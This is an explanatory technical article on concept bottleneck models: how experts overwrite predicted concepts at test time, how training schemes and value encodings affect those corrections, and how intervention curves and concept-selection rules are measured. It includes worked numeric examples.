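# Correcting Predicted Concepts at Test Time and Editing Hidden Activations

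## Concept layers, hidden activations and what an intervention changes

Radiologists grade knee osteoarthritis by looking for signs on an X-ray, such as bone spurs or a narrowed space between the bones. Most neural networks for this task predict the grade directly from the pixels. A concept bottleneck model (CBM) first predicts a value for each sign and then computes the grade from those values alone. If the model reports a bone spur that a radiologist recognises as an artefact, she can correct that value, and the model then computes a new grade from the corrected values. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives this example and introduced the architecture's name. Researchers had already tried the idea on faces and animals by 2009, but networks that skipped the concepts soon became more accurate than those early versions.

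The signs are the model's concepts. A concept intervention replaces one or more predicted concepts at test time, when the trained model is run on new inputs, and then recomputes the output. It changes the model's value for the bone spur, but not the patient's knee or the image. *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a work on benchmarks for these models, lists editing the raw input as a separate kind of intervention. If a detector wrongly finds dots in a photograph of unmarked skin, a user can set the predicted value for "dots" to 0. Editing the input would mean altering a photograph so that dots appear or vanish, then rerunning the whole model.

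Most trained networks have no layer whose units were trained to represent named concepts. Someone who wants such a network to predict as if there were no bone spur has to edit its hidden activations, the numbers in an intermediate layer. The aim is the same as the radiologist's, but it is no longer obvious which numbers to change, or by how much.

### The concept encoder and the label predictor

Each CBM training example has an input x (the pixels), the true values c of k concepts, and a label y (the grade). The concept encoder g maps the input to k predicted concepts, ĉ = g(x), where the hat marks a prediction. The label predictor f maps those predictions to the final output, so the model computes ŷ = f(g(x)). The encoder is usually much larger than the label predictor. For the knee X-rays, Koh and colleagues used a pretrained 18-layer image network as the basis of g and a small three-layer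 network as f. For a second task, identifying birds from photographs, they used a single linear layer as f.

Almost any network can take this form if we resize one layer to k units, one for each concept, and add a term to the training loss that pushes each unit to match its concept. People have to supply concept labels only for training, because the model predicts the concepts itself at test time.

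Correcting a predicted concept can change the label in a CBM because the label predictor f takes the predicted concepts ĉ as its only input. A network could instead predict the concepts and the label in separate branches from the same hidden layer. Such a network may predict bone spurs very well, but overwriting that prediction doesn't change the grade, because the grade isn't computed from it.

Task accuracy measures how well f(g(x)) predicts the label, and concept accuracy measures how well g(x) predicts the concepts, averaged over all of them. Koh and colleagues treat concept accuracy as a precondition for meaningful interventions. If the unit labelled "bone spur" does not track bone spurs, there is little reason to expect that setting it to the correct value will have the effect the radiologist intends.

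### Three training schemes

The two parts can learn separately, one after the other or together, and the choice decides which concept values f receives during training.

In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from the input, and f learns to predict the label from the true concept values. At test time, f takes g's predictions as input for the first time.

Sequential training fits g in the same way but fits f on the predicted values g(x). This lets f adapt to the encoder's mistakes. For example, if the encoder often misses faint bone spurs, f can learn to give the spur value less weight.

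Joint training fits both parts at once, by minimising this sum over the training examples:

task loss(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ concept loss(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

Here too f receives predicted values, but the task loss also trains the encoder, so it can move a predicted concept value away from its label where that improves the final prediction. A larger λ penalizes such departures more heavily. As λ approaches zero, the concept labels stop affecting training and the model becomes an ordinary network. As λ grows without limit, the scheme approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues searched over λ and, among the models whose concept accuracy stayed high on held-out data, kept the one with the highest task accuracy. This gave λ = 1 for the X-rays and λ = 0.01 for the birds.

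The choice of scheme matters when someone corrects a concept, because the correction replaces a predicted value in f's input with the true one. Independent training trains f only on true values, while the other two schemes train it only on predicted values. If a radiologist corrects two signs out of ten, f receives two true values and eight predicted ones, a mixture that none of the three schemes trains it on.

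### What a concept value can be

For a concept that is either present or absent, the simplest prediction is a probability. A model that passes this probability straight to f uses soft concepts. In *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez contrast soft concepts with hard ones, where f accepts only 0 or 1. One way to get a hard value is to threshold the probability at 0.5. Havasi and colleagues instead average over the possible values. If the encoder gives a bone spur a probability of 0.9, and the spur is the only concept, the model computes one prediction with the spur and one without, and weights them 0.9 and 0.1. With many concepts, there are too many combinations to list, so the model draws random samples of whole concept vectors.

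Soft values can carry more information than hard ones. A person would read both 0.83 and 0.87 as "probably present", but f can treat them differently, so the encoder can use the difference to pass on information that the true concept value does not contain. Researchers call this leakage. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace it to the training objective, which requires each component to encode its concept but does not prevent it from encoding other information.

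Many classifiers pass f a logit, the unbounded score from which the probability is computed. A logit ℓ corresponds to the probability 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), so a probability of 0.5 is a logit of 0, 0.9 is about 2.2 and 0.99 about 4.6. Koh and colleagues connected f to the logits in their sequential and joint bird classifiers. Certainty has no finite logit, so anyone setting a concept to "definitely present" in such a model must choose a finite value to represent it. This problem doesn't arise with the knee X-rays, because their concepts are graded severities that the encoder predicts directly as numbers.

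A concept can also take up more than one number. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, represent each concept by a concept embedding, a vector of m numbers, which they build in four steps:

1. A neural network turns the input into a hidden vector.
2. For each concept, two small layers turn that hidden vector into two embeddings, one for the concept being present (the "active" embedding) and one for its being absent ("inactive").
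3. A scoring function, which all concepts share, reads both embeddings and outputs a probability p that the concept is present.
4. The model mixes the two in proportion, p × active + (1 − p) × inactive, and passes the mixture to f.

If the model gives a bone spur a probability p of 0.1, f receives a mixture of 90% inactive embedding and 10% active embedding. When an expert who knows the spur is there sets p to 1, f receives only the active embedding. Both embeddings depend on the input, so the vector for "spur present" differs between X-rays and can still carry other information about each X-ray after the correction. In a scalar model, the corrected value is 1 for every X-ray, so it can't carry any other information.

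*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives one definition that covers these variants. The encoder outputs k representations of m numbers each, a scoring function turns them into k concept probabilities for a person to inspect, and f takes the representations as input. The soft model is the case where m = 1 and the scoring function returns its input unchanged.

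### Incomplete concept sets and residual channels

The concepts often do not fully determine the label, which complicates all of this. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of an animal classifier with no concept for scales, which will struggle to recognise reptiles however well it predicts fur and stripes. Researchers also remove concepts for practical reasons. The knee data began with 18 clinical signs besides the grade, but Koh and colleagues dropped eight, including cysts and wear of the bone, because each was absent from at least 95 per cent of the training images, leaving too few positive examples to learn from.

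Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, call a concept set incomplete when H(Y | C) > 0, meaning that the label Y remains uncertain even when every concept value in C is known and correct. Espinosa Zarlenga instead counts a set as complete when I(Y; X | C) is close to zero, meaning that the input X adds almost no information about the label once the concepts are known. The first quantity equals the second plus whatever uncertainty remains when both the input and the concepts are known. If two radiologists would grade the same X-ray differently, the concept set is incomplete by the first test, though it may pass the second. A better model of the image could repair only the second kind of shortfall. Havasi and colleagues turn the second test into a score by dividing the information that the concepts carry about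 the label by the information that the concepts and the input carry together. The score runs from 0, where the concepts carry no information about the label, to 1, where they carry all the relevant information.

The usual fix is a residual channel, a set of extra unlabelled activations r that the model computes from the input and passes to f alongside the concepts, so that the prediction becomes f(ĉ, r). Such models are also called hybrid CBMs. The channel can be much wider than the concept layer. For example, one hybrid model in Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments has 500 unlabelled activations and 22 concepts. In Havasi and colleagues' version, r consists of a few binary variables, and a user who wants the known concepts alone to explain the prediction can average out r.

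Verghese and colleagues define an intervention as changing ĉ while leaving r as it was. Koh and colleagues had already pointed out the drawback that r can carry its own evidence about bone spurs. The radiologist may set the spur value to "absent" while f still receives, through r, the pattern that suggested a spur. Concept embeddings also add capacity, but they attach it to individual concepts, whereas a residual channel isn't tied to any concept.

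### Networks with no concept layer

An ordinary network can also be written as f(g(x)), where g is the part up to any chosen hidden layer, f is the rest, and z = g(x) is the vector of activations at that layer. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (Laguna, Marcinkevičs et al., 2024) starts from such a split in a network trained only on inputs and labels. Unlike the concept layer of a CBM, z has no units assigned to particular concepts. Information about bone spurs may be spread over many units, and any of those units may also respond to other features of the image.

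To find out what z contains, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts concept values from hidden activations. The probe learns from examples with concept labels while the network stays fixed. Laguna and colleagues need only a small labelled validation set for this, while a conventional CBM needs concept labels throughout its training data. The probe can be linear, using a weighted sum of the activations for each concept, or nonlinear, which lets it pick up more complicated patterns.

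The network doesn't use a probe's output, so changing the probe's bone spur prediction from 0.9 to 0 leaves the grade unchanged, just as it does in the branching network. To intervene, one must change the activations z until the probe gives the desired output. Many different changes would do this, because a linear probe for a single concept imposes only one condition on a vector that may contain hundreds of numbers. Koh and colleagues saw this as a basic limitation of reading concepts from already trained networks, because even with a good probe, it was unclear to them how to alter the activations so as to change one concept alone.

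One can convert the probed network to the first architecture by keeping the trained layers up to the cut and fitting a new f that receives only the probe's outputs. The result is a post hoc CBM, which permits direct overwriting of concepts but discards the original f and any other information it used from z.

### The datasets

Five collections of images recur in this research.

- **OAI**, from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, has 36,369 knee X-ray observations from 4,172 patients, with ten clinical concepts and a four-level severity grade in the version that Koh and colleagues prepared.
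- **CUB** has 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, and most studies use 112 of its yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape.
- **AwA2** (Animals with Attributes 2) has 37,322 photographs of animals, with 85 yes-or-no attributes and a species label.
- **SkinCon** consists of photographs of skin disease that dermatologists have annotated with clinical concepts.
- **MIMIC-CXR** consists of chest X-rays from a Boston hospital with attributes extracted from radiologists' reports, of which Laguna and colleagues use 13 as concepts to predict whether the image shows any finding.

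The "true" concept values in these collections are assigned in different ways. CUB's come from crowdworkers, who often disagreed, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows have black wings, every crow counts as black-winged. All photographs of a species then share one set of concept values, even where a bird is young or its wing is out of sight. AwA2 also assigns its attributes to whole classes. The OAI values belong to individual knees, but some are missing. Except for joint space narrowing, radiologists assessed the signs only in participants who had at some point reached a certain grade in at least one knee, and the dataset's users set the missing values to zero. A zero for "bone spur" can therefore mean either that a radiologist found none or that no radiologist recorded the sign.

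## Overwriting a predicted concept and measuring the effect

Suppose a small CBM predicts the probability of severe arthritis from two concepts, each a probability between 0 and 1. Its label predictor is linear:

score = 1.5 × spur + 1.0 × narrowing − 1.2

The score is a logit, which the model converts into a probability. For one X-ray, the encoder outputs 0.2 for a bone spur and 0.9 for a narrowed joint space. The score is 0.3 + 0.9 − 1.2 = 0.0, so the probability of severe arthritis is 0.50. A radiologist who sees a clear spur sets the spur value to 1. The score becomes 1.5 + 0.9 − 1.2 = 1.2, and the probability rises to 0.77.

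The encoder doesn't run again, so the narrowing value stays at 0.9. In a linear label predictor, correcting one concept changes the score by the concept's weight times the encoder's error, which here is 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. Setting narrowing to 1 as well would add only 1.0 × 0.1 = 0.1.

### Writing in the new value

The example copies the true value into the concept layer. This works whenever the label predictor f takes concept values on the same scale as the concept labels, as in the knee X-ray models, where the concepts are graded severities. Koh and colleagues rescaled the severities to a common mean and spread before training, so a radiologist's reading must be rescaled the same way before it is copied. In a model with soft concepts, the user writes 0 for "absent" and 1 for "present". Copying requires no choice of constant, but an encoder rarely outputs exactly 0 or 1, so an f trained on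 predicted probabilities receives a value at the edge of its training range.

If f takes logits, there is no finite true value to copy. Koh and colleagues instead use the logits that the encoder produced for that concept on the training data, setting the new logit to their 5th percentile if the concept is absent and their 95th if it is present. For example, if the 95th percentile for bone spurs is 3, a radiologist who confirms a spur sets the logit to 3, which corresponds to a probability of 0.95. This keeps the new value within the range that f received for that concept in training.

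The choice of 5 and 95 is arbitrary and affects the result. If the 99th percentile were 5 and the concept's weight in f were 1.5, using the 99th instead of the 95th would add another 3 points to the score. The percentiles also come from all training images, whether or not they show the concept. The rarest concepts that Koh and colleagues kept for the bird images are present in 10 of the 200 species, or about 5 per cent of the photographs. Even if the encoder ranked every photograph correctly, the 95th percentile for such a concept would fall at the boundary between birds that have it and birds that don't, so writing in that value would give f only a weak signal that the concept is present.

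Correcting a concept can also make its true value less likely when the encoder is already confident. One training image in twenty has a logit above the 95th percentile. If the encoder outputs 4.5 for a spur and a radiologist confirms it, the rule lowers the logit to 3 and the probability from 0.99 to 0.95. *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) raises this objection and requires that a correction always make the true concept value more likely. Its model predicts a joint normal distribution over the concept logits. To correct a concept, the model searches a confidence region around its own prediction for the logits that make the true values most likely, and it allows movement only in the direction of the correction. An ordinary CBM can't use this method because it doesn't compute the covariances that define the region.

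Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, also point out that the percentile rule can make a prediction worse when the concept was already right. They add that there is no exact way to tell whether a logit was right. Counting it as right whenever its sign matches the true value would also be a convention.

Their own approach avoids the difficulty by turning each positive logit into 1 and each negative logit into 0 before passing them to f, so confirming a concept that was already correct no longer changes the prediction. They train a sum of small decision trees on these binary values to imitate the original label predictor. On the CUB birds, the trees are less accurate than the original linear model before any corrections (75.9 per cent against 79.8), but overtake it after three rounds of correction, each covering up to three concepts.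 On TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which the backgrounds change between training and testing, they overtake it after one round. Shen and colleagues credit part of this gain to the binary values, but the two models also received their corrections in different orders, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the values.

*Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) compares the rules more directly by combining each with several ways of choosing which concepts to correct. Besides the percentile and confidence-region rules, it tests the hard rule, which writes in 0 or 1, and a softened version that writes in 0.05 or 0.95. The hard rule usually gave the best or nearly the best task accuracy, though the confidence-region rule often gave better concept accuracy. The hard rule is also the simplest, so it seems a sensible default for users who mainly want a better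 final answer, wherever f accepts probabilities.

With concept embeddings, the user sets the probability p to 0 or 1, which replaces the mixture of two vectors with one of them. Suppose the active embedding for a spur is (2, −1) and the inactive one is (−1, 0.5). With p = 0.1, f receives (−0.7, 0.35). Once the radiologist sets p to 1, f receives (2, −1). The model has learned both vectors, so nobody has to invent a number for "definitely present". A single correction can also change many of f's inputs. In the CUB models of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, each concept has 16 numbers, which all change together. But the radiologist can verify only that the spur is there, not what else the active embedding contains.

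### The first systematic test

Koh and colleagues tested corrections on both the knee X-ray and bird datasets. In place of human experts, they used a simulated oracle that looked up the true value of any concept in the dataset. They measured how the error changed as the oracle supplied more values.

For the X-rays, they corrected the concepts in a fixed order, chosen using separate validation data. They measured root mean square error (RMSE) on a grade from 0 to 3. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

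This suggested to Koh and colleagues that a radiologist and a model together might do better than either alone, though they noted that confirming it would take careful studies with people. The corrections mostly came from a single radiologist's readings. For the grade, two radiologists read each X-ray, and a third settled certain disagreements.

The test on birds was more complicated because many of the 112 concepts describe the same property, such as "the wing is red" and "the wing is black". Koh and colleagues corrected such concepts as a group, assuming that a person asked about the wing would name its colour. They chose the groups in random order, so many of the corrections were probably irrelevant to the bird, and a large gain required correcting several groups.

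The errors before any correction were as follows, with a standard network that ignores the concepts for comparison.

| Training scheme | X-ray error (RMSE) | Bird error (share misclassified) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.240 |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.243 |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.199 |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 0.175 |

On the X-rays, the independent model had slightly higher error than the other two CBMs before any correction, but the lowest error once the oracle had corrected all ten concepts. Koh and colleagues' explanation is that only the independent model's f had been trained on true concept values.

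Corrections also worked best on the independent model for the birds, although there it started with about the same error as the sequential one. The joint model started with the lowest error of the three CBMs but did not improve. Besides their training schemes, the models differed in the inputs to f. The independent f takes zeros and ones, so the oracle could copy in the true values, while the sequential and joint models use logits, which the oracle had to set with the percentile rule.

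To see how much the logits mattered, Koh and colleagues trained another joint model whose f takes probabilities instead. Its error before correction was higher, at 0.224 against 0.199, perhaps because converting logits into probabilities makes training harder, but corrections worked better. This fits the suspicion that the percentile rule was partly why corrections worked less well on the first joint model. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the rule's effect, because the models differed in their training inputs as well as their corrections.

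In a second variation, Koh and colleagues replaced the small three-layer f for the X-rays with a single linear layer. Task and concept accuracy before correction stayed about the same, but corrections helped less. This also happened in the independent model, even though its f had learned from true values, so corrected values were a familiar kind of input. Koh and colleagues couldn't explain the result. One possibility is that a linear layer can't fully capture how the signs combine into a grade, and that the encoder's errors hide this until they are corrected.

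Corrections didn't help every X-ray model either. The error of one joint model, trained with little weight on the concept labels, rose slightly.

The bird results are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge. Their oracle makes no mistakes, whereas a person may misjudge a wing or a beak. It also supplies the values shared by the whole species, so once it has corrected every group, f receives the standard description of that species, apart from any hidden parts. The independent f learned to name the species from that same description. High accuracy after full correction is therefore much less impressive than it would be if someone had read the values off each photograph.

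They also tried to avoid correcting parts of a bird that the photograph doesn't show. In the main text, they write that they replaced a value only if the concept was visible, but in the appendix, they write that they set the values of hidden concepts to 0. The first procedure leaves the encoder's prediction about a hidden beak in place, while the second replaces it with zeros, the input f would get for a beak with none of the listed shapes.

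### Intervenability

Laguna and colleagues turned the idea behind these tests into a single quantity, which they call intervenability. It is the average fall in task loss that concept interventions bring about:

intervenability = E₍ₓ,c,y₎ E_c′∼π [ L(f(g(x)), y) − L(f(c′), y) ]

Here L is the task loss, E is an average, and c′ is the concept vector after the intervention. The first term in the brackets is the loss on the model's ordinary prediction, and the second is the loss after the intervention. The value is positive if interventions help on average and negative if they do harm.

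The distribution from which c′ is drawn is written π. It describes how someone intervenes, including how many concepts they change, which ones, and what values they write in. In the tests on birds, concept groups are chosen at random and set to their true values. In a study with real users, the users' choices would replace π.

In the arthritis example, suppose the patient does have severe arthritis and the loss is cross-entropy, −ln of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. The loss before correction is −ln 0.50 = 0.69. Correcting the spur lowers it to 0.26, a fall of 0.43. Correcting only the narrowing lowers it to 0.64, a fall of 0.05. If π always chooses the spur, this X-ray contributes 0.43 to the average. If π chooses one of the two concepts at random, it contributes 0.24. Only π differs between the two cases, so an intervenability score means little unless we know which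 π was used.

The definition allows π to depend on the true label y. This can be useful for analysis, but a radiologist can't choose corrections this way because she doesn't yet know the label.

The score also depends on the model's initial loss. When that loss is high, the model has more room to improve, so it can have higher intervenability than a better model and still make worse predictions after correction. Laguna and colleagues apply the same measure to ordinary networks, where c′ affects the output through edited activations.

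### Reading an intervention curve

An intervention curve plots task error or accuracy against the number of concepts corrected. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) describe a typical procedure in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*. They choose concept groups at random, replace the predictions with true values and measure accuracy for each number of groups. They repeat this five times and average the results, so that the curve depends less on any one random choice of groups.

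The curve starts at the model's performance without corrections, and its slope is the gain from each further correction. At the end point, the user has corrected every concept. In a CBM with one number per concept, the encoder's predictions then no longer affect the output, so any remaining error comes from f or from a concept set that doesn't determine the label. This isn't true of concept embeddings, whose vectors still depend on the image after correction, or of models with a residual channel.

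If the curve plots average task loss, intervenability is the drop from the start of the curve to a later point. If R(j) is the average loss after correcting j randomly chosen concepts, intervenability for corrections of that size is R(0) − R(j). A curve that plots accuracy can look different. If a correction raises the probability of the right answer from 0.6 to 0.8, the loss falls, but accuracy stays the same because the model's answer was already right.

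Slopes can be compared only when the curves use comparable steps. One step may be a single concept, a group of concepts or, in the curves of Almudévar and colleagues, a percentage of all concepts. The order in which concepts are corrected also affects the slope. The X-ray curves drop quickly partly because Koh and colleagues corrected the most useful concepts first, while a random order spreads the same total gain over more steps.

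Curves often cross, which makes it hard to call one model better than another. Galliamov and colleagues found that CBMs with hard concepts started with low accuracy and gained little from the first few corrections, but became very accurate once most concepts were right. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found that hybrid models, which have a residual channel, were highly accurate without corrections but fell behind even CBMs with one number per concept after several. A doctor who has time to check two signs should compare the models after two corrections, even if a different model would be more accurate after twenty.

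Researchers sometimes reduce a curve to one number. If I(i) is the accuracy after correcting i of n groups, Galliamov and colleagues use two such summaries:

- the average accuracy along the curve, (1/n) Σᵢ I(i)
- the average gain per group, (1/n) Σᵢ [I(i) − I(i−1)]

The intermediate terms in the second sum cancel, leaving (I(n) − I(0))/n, which depends only on the two ends of the curve. For example, two models might both start at 70 per cent accuracy. With one, two, three and four groups corrected, the first reaches 80, 86, 89 and 90 per cent, and the second 66, 64, 75 and 90. Both gain an average of 5 points per group, although the second gets worse before it improves. Average accuracy distinguishes them, at 86.25 per cent for the first and 73.75 for the second.

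Galliamov and colleagues saw pronounced dips like this in the middle of the curves for jointly trained CBMs with soft concepts, but steadily rising curves for versions trained with a penalty on the information that concept values carry about the input. Their summary for CUB gives the same ranking, with an average accuracy of 54.4 per cent for the plain model and 65.6 for one of the penalised versions. But that version already scored 72.7 per cent with no corrections, and a curve that starts there and only rises can't average 65.6. The 72.7 and 65.6 figures may come from different training runs, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact values.

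### Why accuracy does not predict the slope

A model's ordinary accuracy is not enough to predict how well it will respond to corrections. Concept accuracy describes only the encoder, while the response also depends on the label predictor f. Task accuracy does involve f, but it only measures how f handles the encoder's predictions. A correction gives f a different input, and two label predictors that agree on the predicted concepts can disagree on the corrected ones.

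For example, take a second label predictor for the same arthritis patient:

score = 0.3 × spur + 1.6 × narrowing − 1.5

With the original predictions of 0.2 and 0.9, the score is again 0.0 and the probability is 0.50. Correcting the spur to 1 raises the probability to only 0.56, compared with 0.77 for the first model. The encoder makes the same mistake in both models, but this f gives the spur much less weight.

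Averaging also hides differences between concepts. An encoder that often misses spurs can have the same concept accuracy as one that often misses narrowing, but with the first label predictor, correcting the missed spurs would change the predictions more. Concept accuracy also usually counts only whether a prediction falls on the right side of a threshold. If the spur is present, predictions of 0.05 and 0.45 are both wrong, but correcting 0.05 moves f's input almost twice as far as correcting 0.45.

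The experiments support this reasoning. In Galliamov and colleagues' tests on CUB, the plain joint model with soft concepts predicted 95.6 per cent of concepts correctly, and the penalised version predicted 96.1 per cent. Their task accuracies were also close, at 70.8 and 72.7 per cent. But the plain model's curve had deep dips, while Galliamov and colleagues report that the penalised model's rose steadily.

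Laguna and colleagues made an even closer comparison, using an ordinary network on synthetic data. They retrained only the part of the network after the hidden layer they edit, so the activations, and the concepts a probe could read from them, stayed the same. Task performance without corrections barely changed either. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it went from 0.686 to 0.695, well within the variation between runs. But the retrained network gained far more from corrections, with a curve comparable to a CBM's.

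## Choosing which concepts to correct first

The order of corrections matters when a radiologist has to stop before checking all ten signs on a knee X-ray, because it determines which concepts she has corrected by then. If she checks all ten, the order doesn't affect the grade, because the label predictor f receives only the final list of concept values. (The result of editing hidden activations can depend on order, because a later edit can disturb an earlier one.) Someone with time to correct 3 of the 112 bird concepts can choose among 227,920 sets, many of which would not change the answer.

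People choose sensible cases to correct when left to themselves, but they correct very little. In the user study *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), the odds that a participant corrected anything were about five times as high when the model's concepts were wrong as when they were right. But even when the concepts were wrong, a typical participant had only a 12 per cent chance of correcting anything, based on the fitted odds, or 35 per cent excluding participants the study classed as "non-interactive". A rule that picks out the one or two values most worth checking might therefore be useful.

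### Six ways to score a concept

Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023) compared six rules in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*. Each rule scores every concept, and the user corrects the highest-scoring concepts first. In the table, ĉᵢ is the predicted probability of concept i and cᵢ is its true value. The model's current label probabilities are ŷ, and they become ŷ₀ or ŷ₁ if the user sets concept i to 0 or 1. H is entropy, which measures uncertainty, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.

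| Rule | Score for concept i | Passes through f |
|---|---|---|
| Random | a random number from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| Uncertainty | H(ĉᵢ) | 1 |
| Contribution | Σⱼ abs(ĉᵢ · ∂fⱼ/∂ĉᵢ) | 3 |
| Expected change | (1 − ĉᵢ) · KL(ŷ₀, ŷ) + ĉᵢ · KL(ŷ₁, ŷ) | 2k + 2 |
| Expected fall in entropy | H(ŷ) − (1 − ĉᵢ) · H(ŷ₀) − ĉᵢ · H(ŷ₁) | 2k + 2 |
| True error | abs(ĉᵢ − cᵢ) | 1 |

The uncertainty rule picks the concept whose probability is closest to 0.5. It does not use f, so it can have the user correct a concept that hardly affects the label.

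The contribution rule multiplies a concept's predicted value, ĉᵢ, by the gradient, which is how fast the output for class j changes as the concept value changes, and adds up the results over all classes. It needs one forward pass, one backward pass for the gradients and another forward pass for the final answer. A concept with a predicted value near zero scores near zero however much weight f gives it, so a bone spur that the encoder has missed completely would rank near the bottom.

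The expected change rule tries both values of each concept and measures how far the label probabilities move. It weights the two results by the probability the encoder assigns to each value. This takes two passes for each of the k concepts, plus one before the corrections and one after. The expected fall in entropy uses the same trials but favours corrections that should make the label prediction more certain.

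Shin and colleagues print this last formula with the opposite sign, as the entropy after the correction minus the entropy before it. They rank concepts from the highest score down, so the printed formula would put first the concept whose correction reduces uncertainty least. The table above gives the version that matches their description. The error is probably only in the text, because the rule was one of the best in some of their experiments.

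Nobody can use the true error rule in practice, because it requires the true concept values before anyone has supplied them. It serves as a benchmark and did exceptionally well on all the datasets, but it isn't a strict upper limit. It ignores f, so it puts a large error in an unimportant concept ahead of a smaller error in an important one.

All six rules need one pass through the concept encoder g. For the 112 bird concepts, the two rules that require the most computation need 226 passes through f. On Shin and colleagues' hardware, each pass through f took about 0.03 milliseconds, for a total of about 7 milliseconds. The encoder took 19 milliseconds, and a person took about 0.7 seconds to label one concept. Random order overtook expected change only in hypothetical cases where labeling took very little time compared with running the model.

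### A case where the rules disagree

Suppose the label predictor is

score = 0.1 × A + 3 × B − 0.65

and the encoder gives concept A a probability of 0.5 and concept B a probability of 0.2. The score is 0.05 + 0.60 − 0.65 = 0, so the label probability is 0.50.

Correcting A moves the label probability to 0.49 if A is absent and 0.51 if it is present. Correcting B moves it to 0.35 or 0.92. The rules give the two concepts the scores below. All logarithms are natural, and the output for the contribution rule is the single score above.

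| Rule | A | B | Corrects first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0.69 | 0.50 | A |
| Contribution | 0.05 | 0.60 | B |
| Expected change | 0.0003 | 0.116 | B |
| Expected fall in entropy | 0.0003 | 0.116 | B |

The last two rows match only because the label probability starts at exactly 0.50. With the sign as printed, the scores in the last row would be −0.0003 and −0.116, and A would come first.

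Here the uncertainty rule wastes the user's first correction on A, since neither answer could have much effect. The example is deliberately extreme, with one weight thirty times the other. When the weights are similar, leaving them out of the rule does much less harm.

### How much a good order saves

On the CUB bird dataset, Shin and colleagues needed 43 corrections to halve the task error when they corrected concepts in random order, but only 12 when they corrected the most uncertain concepts first. After 20 corrections, the error had fallen by less than 4 percentage points in random order and by more than 16 in order of uncertainty.

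On SkinCon, the expected change rule did best among those a user could apply, but its lead over random order was smaller than on CUB. There was also less to gain, because the error was still about 29 per cent after every concept was correct, whereas on CUB it fell to zero.

The order of corrections also affects how hard CBMs compare with soft ones. Galliamov and colleagues saw the slow early gains in hard CBMs when correcting concepts in random order. In Shin and colleagues' tests, hard CBMs again started with higher error than soft ones, but correcting concepts in order of uncertainty closed the gap much faster than correcting them in random order.

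The CUB results use concept values shared by all photographs of a species. When Shin and colleagues used each photograph's own labels instead, correcting concepts in random order or in order of uncertainty did not lower the error.

No rule performed best in every setting. Results varied most for the rule based on the expected fall in entropy. It did worse than random order on synthetic data where no two classes were designed to resemble each other, but it beat every other usable rule when the classes came in clusters of ten with nearly identical concept values. Shin and colleagues suggest that reducing uncertainty about the label helps most when the model has to tell similar classes apart.

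The uncertainty rule lost its advantage when noise added to the inputs made the encoder very inaccurate. The proposed explanation is that the encoder's uncertainty no longer showed where its mistakes were.

The training scheme matters too. As in Koh and colleagues' tests, corrections generally worked best after independent training. On CUB, choosing concepts by the expected fall in entropy did worse than random order when the model had been trained sequentially or jointly with logits. On SkinCon, corrections raised the error under the sequential and joint schemes whichever rule chose them, so a better order can't fix a model that responds badly to true concept values.

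### Groups, batches and the expert's time

Shin and colleagues corrected the bird concepts in groups, such as all the wing colours, and scored each group by averaging the scores of its concepts. To halve the error on CUB, they had to correct 11 of the 28 groups in random order, or 7 when they started with the most uncertain. The contribution rule no longer beat random order, perhaps because averaging hid the differences between concepts.

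They conclude that correcting groups is generally less effective than correcting single concepts for the same budget, but this depends on what the budget counts. A group contains four concepts on average, so 7 groups contain about 28 values, more than twice the 12 needed when the user chooses concepts one at a time. If a person can settle a whole group with one answer, however, 7 groups take only 7 questions. With random order, 11 groups contain about 44 values, almost the same as the 43 single corrections, but take only 11 questions.

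A user can also pool corrections across cases. A hospital with 100 X-rays and time for 300 corrections could make three per image, or correct the 300 highest-scoring values in the whole batch. In Shin and colleagues' tests, pooling was at least as effective, and usually more so, because it doesn't use corrections on easy images. The contribution rule gained little from pooling. Shin and colleagues attribute this to their linear f, whose gradients are the same for every image. Pooling also requires all the cases to be available before anyone starts, so it can't be used where patients need an answer as they arrive.

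These counts treat every correction as taking the same amount of time. When Shin and colleagues used the labelling times recorded in CUB for individual concepts, expected change still beat random order, but it tended to choose the concepts that take longer to label first.

### Including the cost in the score

Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, include the cost in the rule itself. Their method, Cooperative Prediction or CooP, gives each concept the score

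α · uncertainty + β · influence − γ · cost

Uncertainty is again the entropy of the predicted concept. Influence is the expected change in the probability of the label that the model currently predicts. The method rescales the components to run from 0 to 1 and uses a small validation set to choose the weights α, β and γ. The user corrects the concept with the highest score, and the method rescores the remaining concepts. The order therefore depends on the image and on the answers so far, unlike the fixed order that Koh and colleagues used for the knee X-rays.

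The influence term can understate the effect of a correction because it averages the possible new label probabilities before comparing them with the current one. In the example above, correcting B could raise the label probability from 0.50 to 0.92 or lower it to 0.35. The average of these two values, weighted by their chances, is 0.467, so the influence of B is only 0.033. For A, the two possible changes cancel completely. If the label probability were a linear function of the concept values, they would cancel for every concept. The expected change rule avoids this by measuring the size of each change before averaging.

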